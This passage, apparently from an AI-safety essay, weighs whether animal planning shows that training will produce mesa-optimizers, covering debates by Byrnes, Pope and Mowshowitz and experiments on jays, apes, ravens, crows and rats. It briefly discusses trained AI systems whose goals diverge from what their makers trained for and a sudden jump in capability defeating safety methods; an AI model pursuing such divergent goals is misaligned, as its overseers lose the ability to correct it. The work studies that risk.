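Another experiment measured how using the ability to learn affected egg-laying. For 24 days, flies had to learn to avoid pineapple one day and orange the next. Flies from the high-learning lines laid fewer eggs than flies from the same lines that never encountered the bitter quinine. The treatment caused no such drop in the control lines, so the quinine alone was probably not responsible. Mery did not track deaths during the experiment, so part of the drop may have come from flies dying rather than from each fly laying fewer eggs.

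In the original experiment, better learning gave flies an estimated 15% fitness advantage. That advantage would disappear if scarce food reduced the survival of the better learners' larvae by 13% compared with the control larvae, because $1.15 \times 0.87 \approx 1$. Better learning could therefore spread where food is plentiful and die out where larvae are crowded, even if experience is equally reliable in both places.

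## The view that evolution is the wrong comparison for training

The accounts so far explain planning in animals by variety, predictability, the layout of the task or the energy available for a brain. Any of them could be right about animals and still not apply to AI, because gradient descent may differ too much from natural selection. Several researchers argue that training a network resembles what happens to one brain during its lifetime. On this view, natural selection is more like the work of the engineers who design the learning algorithm.

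### Two ways to match the parts

Byrnes makes this case at length in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). The middle column below gives the usual matching, and the right-hand column gives his.

| In biology | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers writing and revising code |
| Genome | No exact counterpart | The code that builds and trains the network |
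| Learning within a lifetime | Adapting to the prompt | Gradient descent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained network in use | The trained network in use |

*Natural selection vs gradient descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, puts the point in machine-learning terms. Selection works on a brain's architecture, starting parameters and learning rules. For a neural network, engineers choose these before gradient descent begins.

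Byrnes argues against one forecast about AI that matches human abilities. In this forecast, engineers run an automated search, the search does most of the design work, and the system it finds then works without further help from the search. He expects at most two of these three things to be true.

He argues partly from history. Engineers who wanted machines with flapping wings studied flight and built prototypes instead of breeding body plans over many generations, and people invented every well-known learning algorithm. He thinks automated design suits programs that take little compute to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as an image classifier that has to recognise trucks of every shape and colour. He thinks it suits learning algorithms less well, because they take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few general principles.

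Time is another obstacle. Under evolution, each newborn starts learning almost from nothing. Byrnes guesses that if each run of an automated search started the same way, it would take at least weeks or months. At one month per run, ten years would allow 120 runs in sequence, far too few to design a learning algorithm from scratch. A learning algorithm found inside a network would also run slowly. To sort a list, for example, it would have to multiply matrices, which is much slower than running ordinary code.

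Most of these reasons concern the discovery of a learning algorithm, whereas a mesa-optimizer only has to search among options. The point about speed also applies to planning, because a network that plans must do so with matrix multiplication. Engineers who want planning may prefer to write the search themselves, as they did for AlphaZero.

Byrnes wrote in 2021 that the comparison with evolution might be reasonable after all if training produced a system that already knows a great deal and can keep extending its knowledge without further changes to its weights. He saw this possibility as the weakest point in his argument. He doubted it would happen, partly because a system that already knows what is in a textbook has little need to learn from it. But he thought the language model GPT-3 had part of this ability. Later models make much better use of their prompts, and developers now train many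 of them to reason at length before answering, so the exception matters more than it did in 2021.

His alternative would also produce planners. The brain-like AI that Byrnes expects would build a predictive model of the world and use foresight to choose actions that lead to high rewards. Engineers would have designed the algorithm that makes this possible. If he is right, AI that plans could arrive regardless of what selected for planning in animals.

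### A billion updates per generation

Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), argues against a different forecast, that the generality of an AI's abilities will jump suddenly and cause existing safety methods to fail. People who expect this "sharp left turn" often cite human history, in which technology advanced rapidly while brains hardly changed.

Pope attributes that history to a difference in speed. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. In other animals, he argues, death erases everything the individual learned, but human culture preserves some of it. Even if culture preserved only one part in 10,000, it would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

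AI training has no comparable waste to recover, because developers keep the model that gradient descent has been improving. Pope also cites a two-level training method that used 10 to 40 times more computing in its inner loop, but later researchers removed almost all of that inner-loop computing and got about the same performance. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can avoid the problem by not using landmines, and they learn nothing else from the explosions.

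Pope's account of animals is too simple. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls it misleading, and a commenter on his post points out that some birds teach their young how to find food. If many species pass on what they learn, that ability alone can't be what set humans apart, though people may pass on far more.

This dispute is about how fast abilities grow. Pope's different use of "inner optimizer" matters more for mesa-optimization. In a reply to a critic, he explains that he means the brain's learning process, not the intelligence that results from it. A network that compared a few hundred moves before each turn in a board game would be a mesa-optimizer even if it learned nothing during the game. Training could therefore produce one without the billion-fold imbalance that Pope describes.

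### The information funnel

The clearest difference between evolution and training is in how much of the finished system the outer process specifies. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries at most 2 bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits or roughly 0.8 gigabytes for the whole genome. Byrnes puts the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, at over 100 trillion in the neocortex alone. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights. If each takes 16 bits to store, the comparison looks like this:

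| | What the outer process sets | Connections | Bits set per connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 6.2 billion bits of DNA | 100 trillion | 0.00006 |
| Network the size of GPT-3 | 2.8 trillion bits of weights | 175 billion | 16 |

Gradient descent can set about 260,000 times as many bits per connection as the genome can. The true gap is probably larger, since the genome also has to specify the rest of the body. Byrnes later corrected his own comparison, noting that a count of synapses does not measure stored information, since synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store none. He still thinks that, even on very cautious assumptions, almost all of a person's knowledge must come from learning.

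The genome is also a poor match for a code file. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) reports that the genome is not the blueprint or algorithm many biologists had imagined. The figure of 6.2 billion bits is only an upper limit on the information the sequence can carry, and does not show how the sequence shapes a brain.

Hubinger and colleagues thought the funnel might favour search in evolution, and noted that ordinary deep learning lacks it. Suppose each prepared response takes 1,000 bits to store. The whole genome could then hold 6.2 million responses and the network 2.8 billion. In an environment with 100 million distinct situations, the network could store a response to every one, while the genome could cover only a small fraction of them.

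Hubinger and colleagues list other pressures towards compact solutions in training: penalties on the size of the weights, the limited capacity of any network, and the tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions even without a penalty. They also suggest that the funnel could return if an automated process designed network architectures and had to find one policy that worked for many problems. Gradient descent may therefore still favour compact procedures, but animals are poor evidence of how strongly it does so.

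The genome's limited capacity also does more to explain why animals learn than why they plan. A short rule for adjusting synapses after each experience can fill a brain with knowledge that no genome could hold. Habit learning acquires such knowledge just as well as planning does.

### What a genome can point to

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner doubts that the genome can contain a circuit that detects thoughts about death and makes a person afraid. Each brain forms the concept of death for itself and need not store it in a predictable place, just as engineers who train a network can't say in advance which of its parts will come to represent trees. The genome can, however, connect a reaction to signals from the eye, because the eye's wiring is predictable.

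Turner uses people who are blind from birth as evidence against the idea that most people's brains develop similarly enough for the genome to specify where a concept will be. Their brains organize some functions very differently, so a circuit that relied on the concept of a person being in the usual place would miss it, yet blind people care about others. He infers that the genome mostly specifies fairly simple machinery, such as the broad systems for learning and reward. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that describing the inborn reward system would take thousands of lines, and describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

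Readers of Turner's post proposed ways around the problem. Systems for regulating hunger and other needs evolved before complex brains, so the genome could attach goals to their signals. It could also supply a crude detector that picks out the right learned circuit at an early stage. Imprinting seems to work like this, which would explain why a duckling can follow a person instead of its mother. Turner remained sceptical, and in August 2022 he gave a 3% chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of mental event.

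What human planning shows about the origin of search depends on which parts of it are inborn. If selection built the planning machinery, people are evidence about what a search over genomes can find. If each brain instead learns to plan, people are evidence about what a process more like gradient descent can find, and the lifetime comparison would then strengthen the case for mesa-optimizers. Byrnes seems to hold some of each view. He thinks the neocortex's learning algorithm chooses actions with foresight, but also that a person can learn a chain of reasoning the same way they learn a sequence of movements.

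Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, rejects the comparison between training and learning within a lifetime. Deep learning has separate phases for training and use, whereas people learn while they act. Training a broadly capable model also takes text from the entire internet. Pope agrees that brains need far less data than GPT-4 did, but he concludes that better architectures are possible. No single comparison fits every feature of training. Gradient descent changes a network's connections directly, as lifetime learning does in a brain, but like evolution it mostly happens before anyone uses the result.

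### Having goals and having the right ones

Much of the public argument is instead about whether a trained system's goals will match what its makers trained it for. According to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent*, the main argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book is of this kind and relies on the mismatch between human goals and reproduction, with condoms as the example.

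The objections often concern goals too. Pope argues that comparing ancient and modern people does not show how one trained system behaves in a new setting, because each person learns afresh. He sees them as more like two systems trained on different data. A summary of his *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* adds that evolution could not penalize a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed, while AI developers can penalize behaviour they dislike. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that evolution has no goals, so people cannot fail to share them.

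None of this settles whether selection produces optimizers. A person who planned every action to have as many descendants as possible would be a mesa-optimizer whose goal closely matched the selection criterion. A moth that circles a lamp until it dies does badly by the same criterion, probably without searching at all. A base optimizer only needs to favour some systems over others, which it can do without having a goal.

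The selective-breeding post proposes that training is more like selective breeding than natural selection. A breeder chooses what to select for and can change it when the animals turn out badly. This could affect the animals' goals, but it has less effect on whether they plan. The experimenters who bred flies for learning and guppies for large brains also chose what to select for, but they could still change the animals' brains only through the genome.

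### No evidence or weak evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), thinks Pope's standard for comparisons is too strict, since dismissing a historical case whenever it has a known mechanism that doesn't apply to AI would rule out most historical cases. He also questions Pope's conditions for repeating the human jump, because an inner optimizer could matter even if nobody created it deliberately and even without billions of times more optimization power than the outer process. Pope replied that the conditions applied only to a jump with the same causes as the human one.

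Mowshowitz suggests that GPT-4 might already simulate people who pursue goals, because this helps to predict what they write. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar route, in which a system that can reason about how people optimize may be able to use the same machinery to do its own optimizing. Language models learn from text written by planners, and nothing comparable was available when planning first evolved. This difference makes mesa-optimizers more likely.

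Mowshowitz's main argument rests on a general principle about evidence. If human abilities had grown gradually over millions of years, and people consciously tried to maximize their descendants, everyone would worry less about AI. If that history would have been reassuring, the actual history must be at least slightly worrying.

Pope answers in terms of probability. Let $G$ be the claim that optimization processes in general tend to produce sharp left turns. The human case multiplies the odds of $G$ by

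$$\frac{P(\text{human jump} \mid G)}{P(\text{human jump} \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Pope thinks that culture made the jump almost certain with or without $G$, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds stay the same. He considers Mowshowitz's alternative history nearly impossible. Both arguments are valid, and the disagreement is about how confident one should be in Pope's explanation. If the jump was certain with $G$ but had only an 80% chance of happening without it, the ratio would be 1.25, and someone who began with 50% confidence in $G$ would move to about 56%. Given the doubts about Pope's account of culture, the jump seems to be weak evidence for $G$ rather than no evidence.

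The existence of planning animals is evidence that selection has a general tendency to produce search, but only if planners would have been less likely to evolve without that tendency. The information funnel is a possible explanation for planning that is specific to biology, so it weakens this evidence.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a little planning is useful, and their argument does not depend on the genome. They contrast a spider, which has to fit its web-building recipe and all its other behaviour into perhaps 50,000 neurons, with a beaver, which has room to imagine what another branch would do for a leaking dam. They admit that they are speculating about beavers. If they are right, any process that rewards performance and proceeds by small steps could produce planning, including gradient descent. But evolution would then only illustrate the argument, which would rest on the claim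 that a little planning improves performance, and researchers could test that directly on networks.

### A case that observers were bound to find

In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, the pessimist keeps returning to human evolution because it is the only example of an outer process producing general intelligence. A single example would be weak evidence even if someone had chosen it at random, and this one is not random. Only creatures with fairly advanced minds can ask how such minds evolved, so they are certain to find at least one case in their own ancestry. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this observer selection effect in 2012 in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*

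Human-level planners might evolve on one suitable planet in ten, or on only one in a billion. If the universe has enough planets, then in either case someone will ask how often planners evolve, and everyone who asks will live on a planet where they did. On this reasoning, our existence does not favour the higher rate over the lower one. Philosophers dispute this reasoning, and some give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, which would favour the higher rate.

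Because of the selection effect, we can't infer from our own case how often selection produces planners, though our case still proves that it can. The same effect applies to every earlier step our ancestors had to take, such as the evolution of neurons and of learning from reward.

Planning in other lineages avoids part of the problem, because people would exist whether or not jays could plan. Suppose two bird lineages could each have evolved planning independently of mammals. The chance that at least one did would be 75% if each had a 50% chance, but only about 2% if each had a 1% chance. One confirmed case would therefore favour the first hypothesis by a factor of about 38. These numbers are invented, but they show why a planning bird could be better evidence than another planning primate, which may have inherited the ability from an ancestor it shares with us.

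The common ancestor of birds and mammals, which lived more than 300 million years ago, already had a forebrain and could learn from reward. If planning has evolved independently since then, that could show how readily natural selection adds planning to a brain of that kind, but not how hard it was to evolve the brain, or whether gradient descent would find planning starting from random weights. Octopuses would be more informative, since their ancestors separated from ours before either lineage had a large brain, but the evidence that they plan is weaker.

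Birds and mammals count as two separate origins of planning only if their common ancestor did not plan. Lizards and turtles descend from the same ancestor, and researchers have found less evidence of planning in them. Good evidence that they plan would make it more likely that birds and mammals inherited the ability from that ancestor.

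## Do animals plan, or does simpler learning explain the results?

If birds and mammals both plan, search may have evolved more than once. But if the apparent planners are only repeating actions that got them food before, humans could be the one clear case. That case would be weak evidence that selection favours optimizers, because human observers would find it even if selection rarely produced planners. The answer therefore depends heavily on a few dozen apes, jays, ravens and crows, and psychologists have argued for twenty years about how to explain their behaviour.

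### What a test has to exclude

Organisms can prepare for the future without foreseeing it. *Instinct vs. Insight* (Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley, 2022) gives the example of *E. coli*, which switches on its genes for digesting maltose a couple of hours before it reaches the part of the gut where maltose is plentiful. A young squirrel stores food before it has ever lived through a winter. Selection can produce such behaviour wherever one event reliably follows another, so a test of planning must use a problem that the animal has no inherited way of solving.

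Current appetite could also explain the results. Science News' *Bird Plans* points out that a cat waiting at a mouse hole is already hunting. Many researchers speak of planning only when an animal acts for a need it doesn't have yet. The definition of a mesa-optimizer is less strict, because an animal that compares routes to food is searching even if it is already hungry. But a choice that appetite alone explains is not evidence of search.

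Reward learning is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Experimenters usually have to teach an animal what a tool does, and the training pairs the tool with food. The animal may later pick the tool because it has become attractive, without considering how to use it.

Many of the experiments also make the animal wait for hours between its choice and the result. These experiments show that the animal can act for a goal it can't see, but a longer wait tests memory more than search. Search doesn't require a long delay between choice and result, since a chess program searches just to choose its next move.

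### Breakfast for scrub-jays

In 2007 Raby, Clayton and colleagues at Cambridge published two experiments with western scrub-jays, which hide food and recover it later. For six days, each jay spent the first two hours of the morning in one of two compartments, only one of which ever contained breakfast. On the sixth evening, for the only time in the experiment, the birds could hide whole nuts in either compartment. The eight jays put most of the nuts in the compartment without breakfast, according to *A meal plan for birds* in Science News Explores. In the second experiment, one compartment offered peanuts in the morning and the other offered food pellets. The jays hid more of each food in the compartment that had offered the other.

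The jays had never recovered food they had hidden in these compartments, so they could not have learned from past rewards which one to choose. Sara Shettleworth, a comparative psychologist, told Science News at the time that the results were the first in any animal to meet the criteria for planning "unambiguously".

*Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes another explanation, which Shettleworth later suggested. Jays may tend to hide each food where they have not found it before. Spreading each food as widely as possible would help protect it from thieves that take only that food. A jay with this tendency would pass both 2007 tests without thinking about the next morning.

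Amodio and colleagues designed a test in which the two explanations lead to opposite results. Nine Eurasian jays visited three compartments in turn over nine days, while the food alternated daily between two kinds. For example, a jay might find peanuts, then macadamias, then peanuts on its three visits to compartment A, the same sequence in C, and macadamias, then peanuts, then macadamias in B. A jay that evens out supplies should hide peanuts in B, where it has found them least often. A jay that expects the alternation to continue should hide them in A and C, because it would expect to find macadamias there on its next visits and peanuts in B.

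The birds did neither. In this experiment, and in a second one that alternated food with no food, an even spread across the three compartments fitted the results best. That does not refute the 2007 findings, because the species was different and a jay would have had to work out two overlapping cycles from nine mornings, which a capable planner could easily fail to do. But the 2007 findings still come from eight birds that each had one chance to hide food per experiment.

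Other experiments tested the role of appetite directly by letting jays eat their fill of one food, which reduces their desire for that food but not for others. The jays still hid it when it was the food they would lack later. But these birds hid and recovered food several times, so when they recovered food they wanted, they could have remembered hiding it and become more likely to do the same again. Amodio and colleagues call this the mnemonic association hypothesis. It can't explain the 2007 experiments, and the evening-out tendency can't explain the ones on appetite, but together the two explanations cover all the published results.

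Jays have some of the knowledge a planner would need. *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (2025) reviews evidence that they remember what they hid, where, and how long ago, and that they can use this knowledge for foods that ripen as well as foods that rot. It also argues that association alone does not explain how they recover their stores. *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) combines such memory with hunger levels and rules that change with reward, without assuming that the bird imagines the future. Even on a generous reading of the 2007 experiment, the jays chose between two places, and a rule to stock the empty one would have been enough.

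### Saving a tool or a token

Experiments with tools avoid some of these problems, since most species have no instincts about plastic pipes. In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) taught bonobos and orangutans to get grapes out of a container by pushing a pipe into a slot. Each ape then entered a room where a transparent panel blocked the container and the pipe lay beside three useless objects. The ape could carry an object out when it left. When it returned an hour later, the panel was gone, and it could get the grapes if it had brought back the pipe.

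*Mental Leap*, in Science News, reports that three bonobos and three orangutans succeeded in an average of 7 out of 16 trials each, with a range from 2 to 15. The best bonobo and the best orangutan then had to keep a tool overnight, for 14 hours, and brought the right one back about half the time. In another test, the apes could still succeed when they couldn't see the container as they chose.

Mulcahy and Call added a control in which the apes had no task to do when they returned but still received food if they brought back the right tool. If the apes had simply learned to associate the tool with food, they should have kept bringing it back. Two of the four never did, and the other two seldom did.

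Daniel Povinelli, who studied ape cognition at the University of Louisiana, was not convinced. He told Science News that the apes knew the pipe from training and had no experience with the other objects, which "might as well be books of Shakespeare". Most of the apes also didn't bring the pipe back consistently until about halfway through the experiment, as one would expect if they were learning an association. It is harder to explain in this way why one orangutan returned with the wrong tool and then reshaped it until it worked.

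In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) tested ravens on tasks for which they should have no inherited preparation. Wild ravens do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter. Five hand-raised birds took part, four in each task. In one task they learned to open a box with a stone of the right size, and in the other they learned, over 35 trials, to give a person a token in exchange for food. Later they chose from a tray that held the stone or token and three useless objects, and had to keep their choice until the box or the person appeared. Some trays also held a piece of food that the ravens liked, but less than the reward they could get by waiting.

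| Wait before use | Small reward on the tray | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| None | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

By choosing at random, the ravens would have been right a quarter of the time without the small reward on the tray and a fifth of the time with it. Kabadayi and Osvath make two arguments against simple learning. First, each bird's first trial in each task of the first 15-minute test was a new problem, and the ravens picked the useful object in all eight of these trials. Second, the ravens resisted the small reward every time when they could use what they chose immediately, but only about 73% of the time when they had to wait. Kabadayi and Osvath reason that the wait should have made no difference if the objects were attractive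 in themselves.

### How learned value can imitate a plan

Both studies trained the animals on the useful object before testing them. In *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), Johan Lind, a zoologist at Stockholm University, simulated how this training would affect an animal that learns but cannot look ahead. He used a model he had published in 2016 with Magnus Enquist and Stefano Ghirlanda.

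The simulated animal keeps two kinds of stored value. One, $v_{S\to B}$, is the value of performing behaviour $B$ when it perceives stimulus $S$, much like the values of the habit rat with two cups. The other, $w_S$, is the value of the stimulus itself. When the animal perceives $S$, does $B$ and then perceives $S'$, both change:

$$\Delta v_{S\to B} = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S\to B})$$

$$\Delta w_S = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S)$$

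Here $u_{S'}$ is the inborn value of what comes next, which is high for food and zero for a token, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The important term is $w_{S'}$, which lets something that regularly comes before food act as a reward itself. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement, and dog trainers use it in clicker training. After a click has been paired with food many times, the dog will work just to hear it.

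The animal then picks a behaviour with probability

$$P(B \mid S) = \frac{e^{\beta v_{S\to B}}}{\sum_{B'} e^{\beta v_{S\to B'}}}$$

so behaviours with higher values are more likely, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the values count. Lind used the same settings throughout: $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 1$, a starting value of 1 for every behaviour, and a food value of 6, or 2 for the small reward.

A simplified raven, which hands over its token in all 35 training trials at no cost, shows how value spreads backwards. In the first trial it takes the token, sees the person, hands the token over and eats. Seeing the person becomes worth $0.2 \times 6 = 1.2$. The value of taking the token actually falls, from 1 to 0.8, because the person had no value yet when the raven took it. From the second trial on it rises, since taking the token now leads to something of value, and after 35 trials it reaches 5.98.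 Meanwhile, five unrewarded tries with a useless object lower that object's value to 0.33. Faced with a token and three useless objects, the raven takes the token with probability

$$\frac{e^{5.98}}{e^{5.98} + 3e^{0.33}} \approx 0.99$$

The real ravens took it 143 times out of 144. The simplified raven succeeds on its first test without considering what will happen 15 minutes later. Success on the first trial therefore rules out learning during the test, but not learning during training.

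Without $w$, the simulated raven picks the token only 19% of the time, because taking the token is never followed directly by food and so its value falls almost to zero. Lind ran both versions for 500 simulated animals per experiment, and the version without $w$ could not reproduce either study. He argues that researchers often reject associative learning after considering only this weaker kind.

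The full model reproduced several patterns in the experiments. The ravens did better than the apes, which had less training and no chance to learn beforehand that the other objects were useless. When a small reward was on the tray, ravens chose almost perfectly if they could use the object immediately, but did worse if they had to wait. Lind explains this difference without assuming that ravens have a sense of time. Without a wait, every choice of the useful object could lead straight to food. With a wait, a raven had to pick up the object once to choose it and again to use it, so only every second pick led to food.

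The model fits other results poorly. It underestimates how often ravens chose the stone, perhaps because these birds already had experience with many objects and people. It also predicts that ravens would almost never choose the small reward over the token, but they did so in 15 of 56 trials when they had to wait. The fit is worst for the control test with apes, who carried the tool less often than the model predicts. Lind suggests that the delay obscured the connection between the tool and the food, or that carrying the tool took more effort than he had assumed. Either could be true, but this was the only test designed to distinguish planning from associative learning, so the associative account is weaker for the apes than for the ravens.

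Lind opens with a paradox, that animal researchers belittle associative learning even though programs based on it beat people at Go and chess. Those programs learn values, but they also look ahead through a tree of possible moves, so they are better examples of learning combined with search.

### Replies and harder tests

In a 2018 reply to other critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what the animal can currently perceive, in areas where it has no inherited predisposition. Lind accepts this definition and points out that his model satisfies it, although the model cannot simulate outcomes. The two sides may disagree more about the meaning of "planning" than about ravens. Osvath and Kabadayi's definition is too broad for deciding whether selection produces mesa-optimizers, because it includes systems that only look up stored values.

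Osvath and Persson had earlier shown, in *Great apes can defer exchange* (2013), that chimpanzees and orangutans can keep a token and trade it after a considerable delay. They conceded that the apes might have selected the token only because training had rewarded it so heavily.

One way to rule out this explanation is to reward every tool, so that past reward no longer favors the right one. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) reports a preregistered experiment that did this, by researchers from both sides of the debate. The crows first learned that a stick works in a tube, a stone on a platform and a hook in a dispenser. Then, using only the tube, they learned a routine in which a crow saw the baited apparatus for a minute, moved next door, chose among five objects five minutes later, and could return to the apparatus ten minutes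 after that.

In the test, the crows saw the platform on some trials and the dispenser on others. The stick now had the strongest recent link with food but was always wrong, and the right tool on one trial was wrong on the next. Of nine crows that began training, four reached the test. They chose correctly in 9, 7, 7 and 3 of 10 trials, compared with 2 expected from random choice. The first three scores are better than chance even if the crows had learned to ignore the two objects that weren't tools.

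This result rules out general attraction to a rewarded object, which Lind's simulation relied on. That matters because, in one test, children under five chose at random between two objects that were both associated with reward, even though they remembered which problem they had seen.

A crow could still pass without simulating anything if it remembered the last apparatus it saw and had three stored pairs of apparatus and tool, such as platform and stone. Boeckle and colleagues think an associative explanation is unlikely but do not rule it out. They propose a control in which the crow watches someone remove or destroy the apparatus before choosing. A crow relying on stored pairs would still take the stone, while one that works out what the stone will achieve should take the piece of apple instead. This is the same test as the emptied cup in the earlier example.

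Lind recommends testing animals without rewards, so that they can't learn the answer during the test. The lever-pressing experiments with rats already work this way. When a moderately trained rat stops wanting the food, it presses the lever less, even though pressing has never led to a bad result, so it must be using some knowledge of which food the lever delivers. This is closer to search than a raven's choice of a token is, although it may involve only a single step.

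Critics had also asked why apes often lost a tool if they were planning to use it. Mulcahy (2018), in *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, reported that an orangutan named Riau secured a large tool in 59 of 60 trials when he could predict that he would need it again, and seldom did so otherwise. This behaviour is consistent with planning, but the evidence comes from one animal, and he could have learned to hang the tool up in response to signs that more food was coming.

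In *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, Lotem and Halpern (2025) treat planning as something that can evolve from associative learning, rather than as an alternative to it. In their model, an animal builds a network of links between things it experiences one after another. A link strengthens with each repetition, fades with time, and becomes permanent if it gets strong enough. Selection adjusts how quickly links strengthen and fade, and which things the animal notices. Small adjustments to these traits can turn simple associations into chains, and chains into a map that the animal can use to plan.

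Lotem and Halpern cite an experiment on house sparrows, which had learned that the colour of sand indicated how likely food was, how much there was and how long it took to handle. When the food was hidden, the birds' choices reflected all three. When it was visible, only handling time affected their choices, since they could see the rest. Simple conditioning does not easily explain such selective use of what they had learned. Lotem and Halpern think the sparrows matched their situation to the network and followed its links forward to predict what would happen. If the animal also compares several of these predictions, it is searching. On this account, selection could produce search in small steps, each with its own benefit, which would remove one of the obstacles in Hubinger and colleagues' toy model.

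### Dolphins and jumping spiders

Two bottlenose dolphins at Disney World, Bob and Toby, learned to drop four weights into a container to get a fish. According to Suddendorf and colleagues, when the experimenters scattered the weights within 20 feet of the container, the dolphins fetched them one at a time. After several dozen trials, the experimenters spread the weights over nearly 150 feet, and the dolphins gradually began to carry several at once, though often two, three or five instead of four.

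Suddendorf and colleagues see at least some capacity to think ahead here. But the change was gradual, whereas an animal that could plan and count would have carried four weights. Carrying more weights per trip also brought the fish sooner, so trial-and-error learning explains the change about as well.

The same dolphins failed a task with a shorter solution. They had learned to drop a weight into a box and then push a stick inside within about 15 seconds, before a door closed. When the experimenters moved the stick more than 80 feet away, the dolphins kept dropping the weight first, found the door shut when they got back, and gave up. Simulating the two possible orders would have shown that fetching the stick first works. The dolphins had enough experience with the box to know each step, so their failure suggests that they did not compare the two orders.

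Jumping spiders, whose brains are no bigger than a pinhead, do better on a problem of similar length. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested 15 species that hunt other spiders. Each spider started on top of a tower surrounded by water, from which it could see one box with prey and one without. To reach the prey, it had to climb down, losing sight of both boxes, and choose between two roundabout walkways, sometimes passing the wrong one first. In all 15 species, spiders chose the right walkway more often than the wrong one.

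Neither past reward for using that walkway nor a tendency to head straight for visible prey can explain this. The spider must keep some record of what it saw from the tower. It might have compared two routes, or it might have traced a path back from the prey with its eyes and remembered only where that path began, without evaluating any alternatives. Because these species hunt by stalking dangerous prey along indirect routes, selection may have given them a procedure that works only for detours. Such a procedure would be a counterexample to the idea that looking ahead requires a large brain, but it would not be a general planner.

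### Inside a rat's brain at a choice point

Behaviour alone cannot show whether the animal planned in any of these cases, because a good enough table of stored responses can reproduce any particular choice. Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, give more direct evidence of what a rat does when it pauses at a fork.

The cells that fire in sequence along the path ahead during these pauses are called place cells. Their sequences, or sweeps, often run down one arm of the fork and then the other. Each sweep happens within one cycle of theta, a brain rhythm that repeats about eight times a second. The sweeps follow one path at a time, so considering more paths takes longer.

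Several other findings fit the idea that the rat is searching through its options. The sweeps run to the goals in front of the rat and coincide with activity in the prefrontal cortex that represents those goals. While the rat looks back and forth, cells in the nucleus accumbens, a region that responds to reward, show activity consistent with evaluating the options. The pauses fade with practice and return when the reward moves, and in theory planning has the advantage over habit early in practice and after such a change.

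These recordings come nearer to meeting Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer than any of the behavioural tests do. The paths are options, the sweeps represent them inside the brain, and the activity in the nucleus accumbens could be the scoring. The recordings do not show that the rat chooses by comparing the scores.

Experiments that disrupt the activity should settle this, but their results are mixed. When researchers temporarily switch off the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, rats pause less and the sequences in the hippocampus are impaired, which suggests that the prefrontal cortex helps start the process. Disrupting the hippocampus itself can make rats pause more, possibly because they keep trying to look ahead but get no usable answer, though the pauses alone are not enough to infer this.

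The hippocampus also produces faster bursts of activity, called sharp-wave ripples, often while the rat stands still. During a ripple, place cells can fire in the order of a path that starts at the rat's location and predicts where it will go next, even if the rat has never taken that path. Blocking the ripples makes rats learn some tasks less well and pause more at forks. But ripples also replay paths backwards after a reward, and represent distant places while the rat rests or sleeps. Some of this activity may store memories or update habits, which would improve later choices without the rat comparing options at the time.

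A 2025 finding also makes the theta sweeps harder to interpret. Abraham Vollan, Edvard Moser and colleagues recorded from freely moving rats and found that the sweeps alternate between left and right from one theta cycle to the next, even when the rats are not at a fork or making a choice. The sweeps extended into places that the rats had never visited and could not reach, and they continued during dreaming sleep. The alternation covers the surrounding space efficiently, so it may be a routine way of keeping track of what is nearby.

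A sweep down the left arm is no longer good evidence, by itself, that a rat at a fork is considering going left. The rat might still use sweeps to examine its options, just as a person can use ordinary eye movements to compare two roads, but the case for search now depends more on the evaluation signals and on how the pauses change with learning.

### Which animals qualify

Habit learning appears to be universal among vertebrates, while the evidence for planning comes almost entirely from mammals and birds. Fish, amphibians and reptiles other than birds can form mental maps of their surroundings, but researchers have found only simpler forms of planning in them, if any.

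Among mammals, the behavioral and neural evidence for planning is strongest in different species. Kabadayi and Osvath report that monkeys fail the tool and token tasks that apes pass, and conclude that the ability arose in the ape lineage. Yet the best neural evidence for simulated journeys comes from rats, which are much more distantly related to us than monkeys are. The tests probably measure different things. Apes and ravens had to prepare for an event minutes or hours away, whereas a rat at a fork needs to look only a few seconds ahead. A mesa-optimizer can have a very short planning horizon, so the rats are the more relevant case, and search in mammals may be far older than the ape lineage.

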